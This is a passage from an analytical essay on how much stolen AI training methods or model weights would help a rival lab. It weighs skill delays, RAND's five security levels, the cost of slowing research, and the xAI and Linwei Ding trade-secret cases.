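months. If $N$ is 12 and $S$ is two, the rival needs five months with the files and saves seven. If $S$ is eight, it needs 11 months and saves only one. If $N$ is four and $S$ is two, using the files would take a month longer than doing without them, so they save nothing.

| | Needs 12 months without the files | Needs 4 months without the files |
|---|---|---|
| Skill delay of 2 months | Theft saves 7 months, so protecting the files is worth a lot | Theft saves nothing |
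| Skill delay of 8 months | Theft saves 1 month, so keeping skilled staff may matter more | Theft saves nothing |

A rival that can match the leader in four months, as in the right-hand column, must already have most of the necessary skill. Even so, it may have its own design that its engineers know well, as several followers of GPT-3 did, and learning the leader's design could take them longer than finishing their own. The bottom right case should be rare, since the leader's method would have to be very different from anything the rival had tried.

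At current gaps, stealing the recipe for a released model seems to save a rival a few months at most. A rival that stays seven months behind the leader will reach the leader's present level in seven months, so $N$ is seven. The theft saves it four months if $S$ is zero and two months if $S$ is two. The true gap may be somewhat longer because companies have unreleased models.

A method that nobody outside the company knows about can be worth much more. OpenAI apparently kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months, and DeepSeek matched it four months after the announcement. A rival that stole the method at the start might have gained most of those ten months. But the rival would also have needed a good base model to use the method on, and DeepSeek did not finish V3 until late 2024.

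### How long a secret is worth guarding

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a secret stays valuable its *shelf life*, which can range from weeks to years. A secret can lose its value when someone invents a better technique or rivals find the same one. They also ask whether outsiders can detect a technique from a company's products. Anyone could see that OpenAI had built a reasoning model, but a small training trick may leave no visible trace.

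The formula for time saved shows roughly how long a secret stays worth stealing. Suppose a company makes a discovery that a rival would need 12 months to match. $N$ falls by one each month as the rival catches up. A theft would stop saving time once the secret is seven months old if the skill delay is two months, and after only one month if the delay is eight. A longer skill delay therefore shortens the time a company needs to guard its files.

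This applies best to secrets that help a rival reach a particular capability. A method that makes every training run cheaper could still be worth stealing after the rival has caught up by a more expensive route.

### RAND's five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need to do to protect its insights from each of the five classes of attacker that Dean uses. They do not recommend a level of protection. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it.

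| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the attack | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, informal limits on who sees sensitive research |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
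| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

They list 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories that include stolen passwords, flawed software, surveillance, physical entry, compromised suppliers and human intelligence operations. Thirty-eight of the 44 come from RAND's earlier study of how to protect model weights.

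Twenty experts supplied the ratings behind the framework, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged how easily each class of attacker could carry out each attack and how well defences would work. They worried most about human intelligence, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or party. They also thought amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these depend on careless staff or bad procedures.

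Most of the 20 raters were security specialists, and only one was an expert in AI research. Their ratings are therefore better evidence about the threats than about how much the defences would slow researchers down.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At level 2, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with colleagues who don't need it. Level 3 has formal compartments with lists of authorised staff. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company should see only one compartment. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

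Dividing work into compartments also helps against recruitment, because an engineer who has worked in only one takes less knowledge to a rival. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and compartments make it harder for colleagues to learn from each other, which is how much tacit skill spreads. At the higher security levels, a company could slow its own staff's learning as well as its rivals'.

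Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers could adopt levels 1 and 2 with little disruption. Level 3 restricts daily work noticeably, but defence contractors already manage something similar. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and might require government help. The experts disagreed most about measures that make research less productive. Most accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

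### Is a 10 percent slowdown worth paying?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says companies should protect their methods before their weights, because when he wrote, they were already inventing the methods for much more powerful future models. He concedes that a single company might lose to its competitors if security slowed it by 10 percent. But he thinks the United States would be better off if every company accepted the slowdown, because keeping 90 percent of its speed as a national advantage is better than losing the whole advantage to immediate theft.

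His comparison exaggerates what a thief gains, because even a rival that reads every file needs time for a training run, plus the skill delay. In the example above, the leader would stay at least three months ahead.

A 10 percent slowdown sets the leader back about 1.2 months of progress a year. If $N$ is 12 and $S$ is two, a theft saves the rival seven months, so the slowdown is worth accepting for that year if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. If $S$ is eight, a theft saves the rival only one month, so the slowdown isn't worth accepting even if it makes theft impossible.

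Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more worried about how much security slows a company down. When he wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he thought no company led its closest competitor by more than a few months. He considers a 50 percent slowdown untenable for a company with so small a lead. The company would lose six months of progress a year, so even in the case where theft saves a rival seven months, security would have to lower the chance of theft by 86 percentage points to make up for the loss.

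These sums cover a single year. Over a longer period, the company keeps paying for security while the rival keeps learning from it. Gan gives a formula that allows for both. If the leader advances at a steady speed $\nu$, the gap in capability eventually settles at

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta},$$

where $a$ is again the speed of the follower's own research and $\delta$ the diffusion rate. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace and owes a share $s$ of its progress to diffusion. By this formula, security that slows the leader by a fraction $c$ increases the lead only if it also cuts the diffusion rate by more than $c/s$.

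| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Cut in diffusion needed to justify a 10% slowdown | Cut needed to justify a 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 63% |
| 40% | 25% | No cut is large enough |
| 0% | No cut is large enough | No cut is large enough |

The top row supports Aschenbrenner, because a 13 percent cut seems achievable if much of the diffusion comes from theft and gossip. But diffusion also includes published papers, distillation and whatever rivals can learn from a company's products, and stronger protection of internal files wouldn't affect most of that. If the skill delay is long, stolen files contribute even less. The bottom row describes a rival that relies entirely on its own research, which secrecy can't slow.

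### Protecting weights first

Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive, because anyone can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He would concentrate on model weights and protect some of the secrets for a limited time. Toner told the Senate that people broadly consider the weights of leading models the most important intellectual property for AI companies to protect.

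The skill delay is another reason for this order. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to do the training run or learn most of the skill needed for it, so the theft saves nearly all of $N$. If $N$ is 12 months, stolen weights save about 12 months whether $S$ is two months or eight, while a stolen recipe saves seven months if $S$ is two and one month if $S$ is eight. If $N$ is four months, the weights save about four months and the recipe saves nothing.

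Weights are also easier to defend. Most employees can use a model without direct access to its weights, so a company can keep the weights on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

The best reason to protect training insights as well as models is that a thief can still use the insights after better models have made a stolen one obsolete.

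| Position | What it needs to be true of $N$ | What it needs to be true of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: protect methods first and accept a 10% slowdown | A year or more | No more than a few months |
| Brundage: avoid expensive protection for most methods | A few months for most methods | Hardly matters if $N$ is short |
| Protect weights first | Long enough for a finished model to be worth stealing | Any length, though a long delay strengthens the case |

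Aschenbrenner and Brundage could agree on $S$ and still disagree about spending, because Aschenbrenner expected America to lead by years and Brundage saw a lead of months. The gaps measured since then are closer to Brundage's figure, although better security might have made them longer.

### Skill that leaves with employees

A company that protects its files perfectly can still lose its skill when employees leave, and the loss is greater if a rival already has the files. Suppose a rival with an $N$ of 12 months has stolen the recipe but faces a skill delay of eight months, and the theft saves it only one month. If it then hires engineers who cut the delay to two months, the theft saves it seven months. A leader that suspects someone has already copied its files may therefore gain more by keeping its experienced staff than by improving its computer security.

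Brundage warns that strict security may annoy researchers so much that they leave for a nearby competitor, or even for another country. He also points out that American AI companies depend on many foreign citizens, so they could not require everyone to have a security clearance.

California law protects a company's files much better than it protects its employees' skill. The state does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a collection of commentary from the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes trade-secret law as one of the few options companies have left. But in a 2020 case, a California court held that a company does not steal secrets by hiring someone who knows a competitor's technology unless there is some separate wrongdoing.

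xAI tested these limits when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found that xAI had not alleged any facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the new employees had used stolen secrets there.

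xAI tried again with a narrower claim, that one engineer had revealed its reinforcement learning methods for Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters. The judge dismissed this version in June. Beck Reed Riden explains that even if the engineer did reveal them, a company that passively receives a secret has not broken the law. xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. The judge later refused to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal fees. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that she did not consider the claims objectively specious.

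The court never addressed whether xAI's methods helped OpenAI, so the case provides no evidence about $S$. But it suggests that a company can't count on the courts to keep a method secret after an employee has described it in an interview. Apple may do better with a suit it filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Apple alleges that a former employee downloaded confidential files after leaving and that OpenAI asked job candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

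### What Linwei Ding's stolen files enabled

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, comes closer to a rival working from stolen files. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023.

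The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

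The files Ding stole from Google described its AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). They would have been more useful for building a data centre than for choosing a training recipe. Ding founded a company in Shanghai in 2023 and told potential investors that he could copy Google's system. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

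Press accounts of the case don't mention any supercomputer or AI model built from the files. As far as the public record shows, the files helped Ding pitch a start-up and did little else. This is weak evidence that a lack of skill causes a long delay, because Ding was not a well-resourced rival and may have lacked the money and chips to build anything. He also had little time, since prosecutors charged him in March 2024, a few months after he left Google.

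The case is more informative about security. Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could see them. The jury rejected this defence, but access on that scale makes theft easier. In late 2023, about 18 months after Ding began copying files, Google learned that he had given a public presentation to investors in China and then discovered the theft. A well-resourced rival could have trained several models in those 18 months.

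### When a few months matter more

The value of a month depends on how fast AI is improving. Gan's main example covers the 18 months between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up throughout, and by Gan's equations the leader covers about 4 percent of the distance in the first three months and nearly half in the last three.

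The same skill delay would therefore protect a far larger lead near the end of this period than at the start, unless the rival also learned faster. It could then be worth preventing even the theft that, in the grid, saves a rival one month, although Gan's numbers are only illustrative.

Secrecy also matters more to a leader that wants to pause, perhaps to make its models safer. In Gan's simpler model, the catch-up time for a follower six months behind rises from 12 months to about 16 if the leader halves the diffusion rate before pausing, and to about 30 if it ends diffusion completely. If a rival instead steals the recipe and has the chips to use it, the time the leader can pause shrinks to $R$, which grows by a month for each month of skill delay, from five months with a two-month delay to 11 with an eight-month delay.

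Better secrecy can delay a rival much less when the rival has as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's fuller model, such a rival catches up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. If training takes three of those months, a stolen recipe could save it at most 1.4 months, so better secrecy would add very little to the pause.

The time a leader has to respond also shrinks as a pause goes on. If two countries agree to pause while their computing power keeps growing, the follower's catch-up time in the main example falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Within that time, the leader would have to notice that the follower had secretly resumed and restart its own research. It would also need to know whether the follower had the leader's files.

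Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He most fears that someone will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before progress accelerates. Such a model might supply much of the skill the thief lacked, so a long skill delay would offer little protection. This risk is a stronger reason to protect those weights than any saving in the grid.

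A company can't wait until then to start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the facilities and staff vetting for level 5 can take years to arrange, and Aschenbrenner expects a sudden crackdown to slow research far more than gradual preparation would. They suggest that companies start planning the slowest parts now if they may need the higher levels. Planning a secure building and a vetting programme should slow research much less than working under level 5 rules, so it can be worthwhile even for a company that leads by only a few months.
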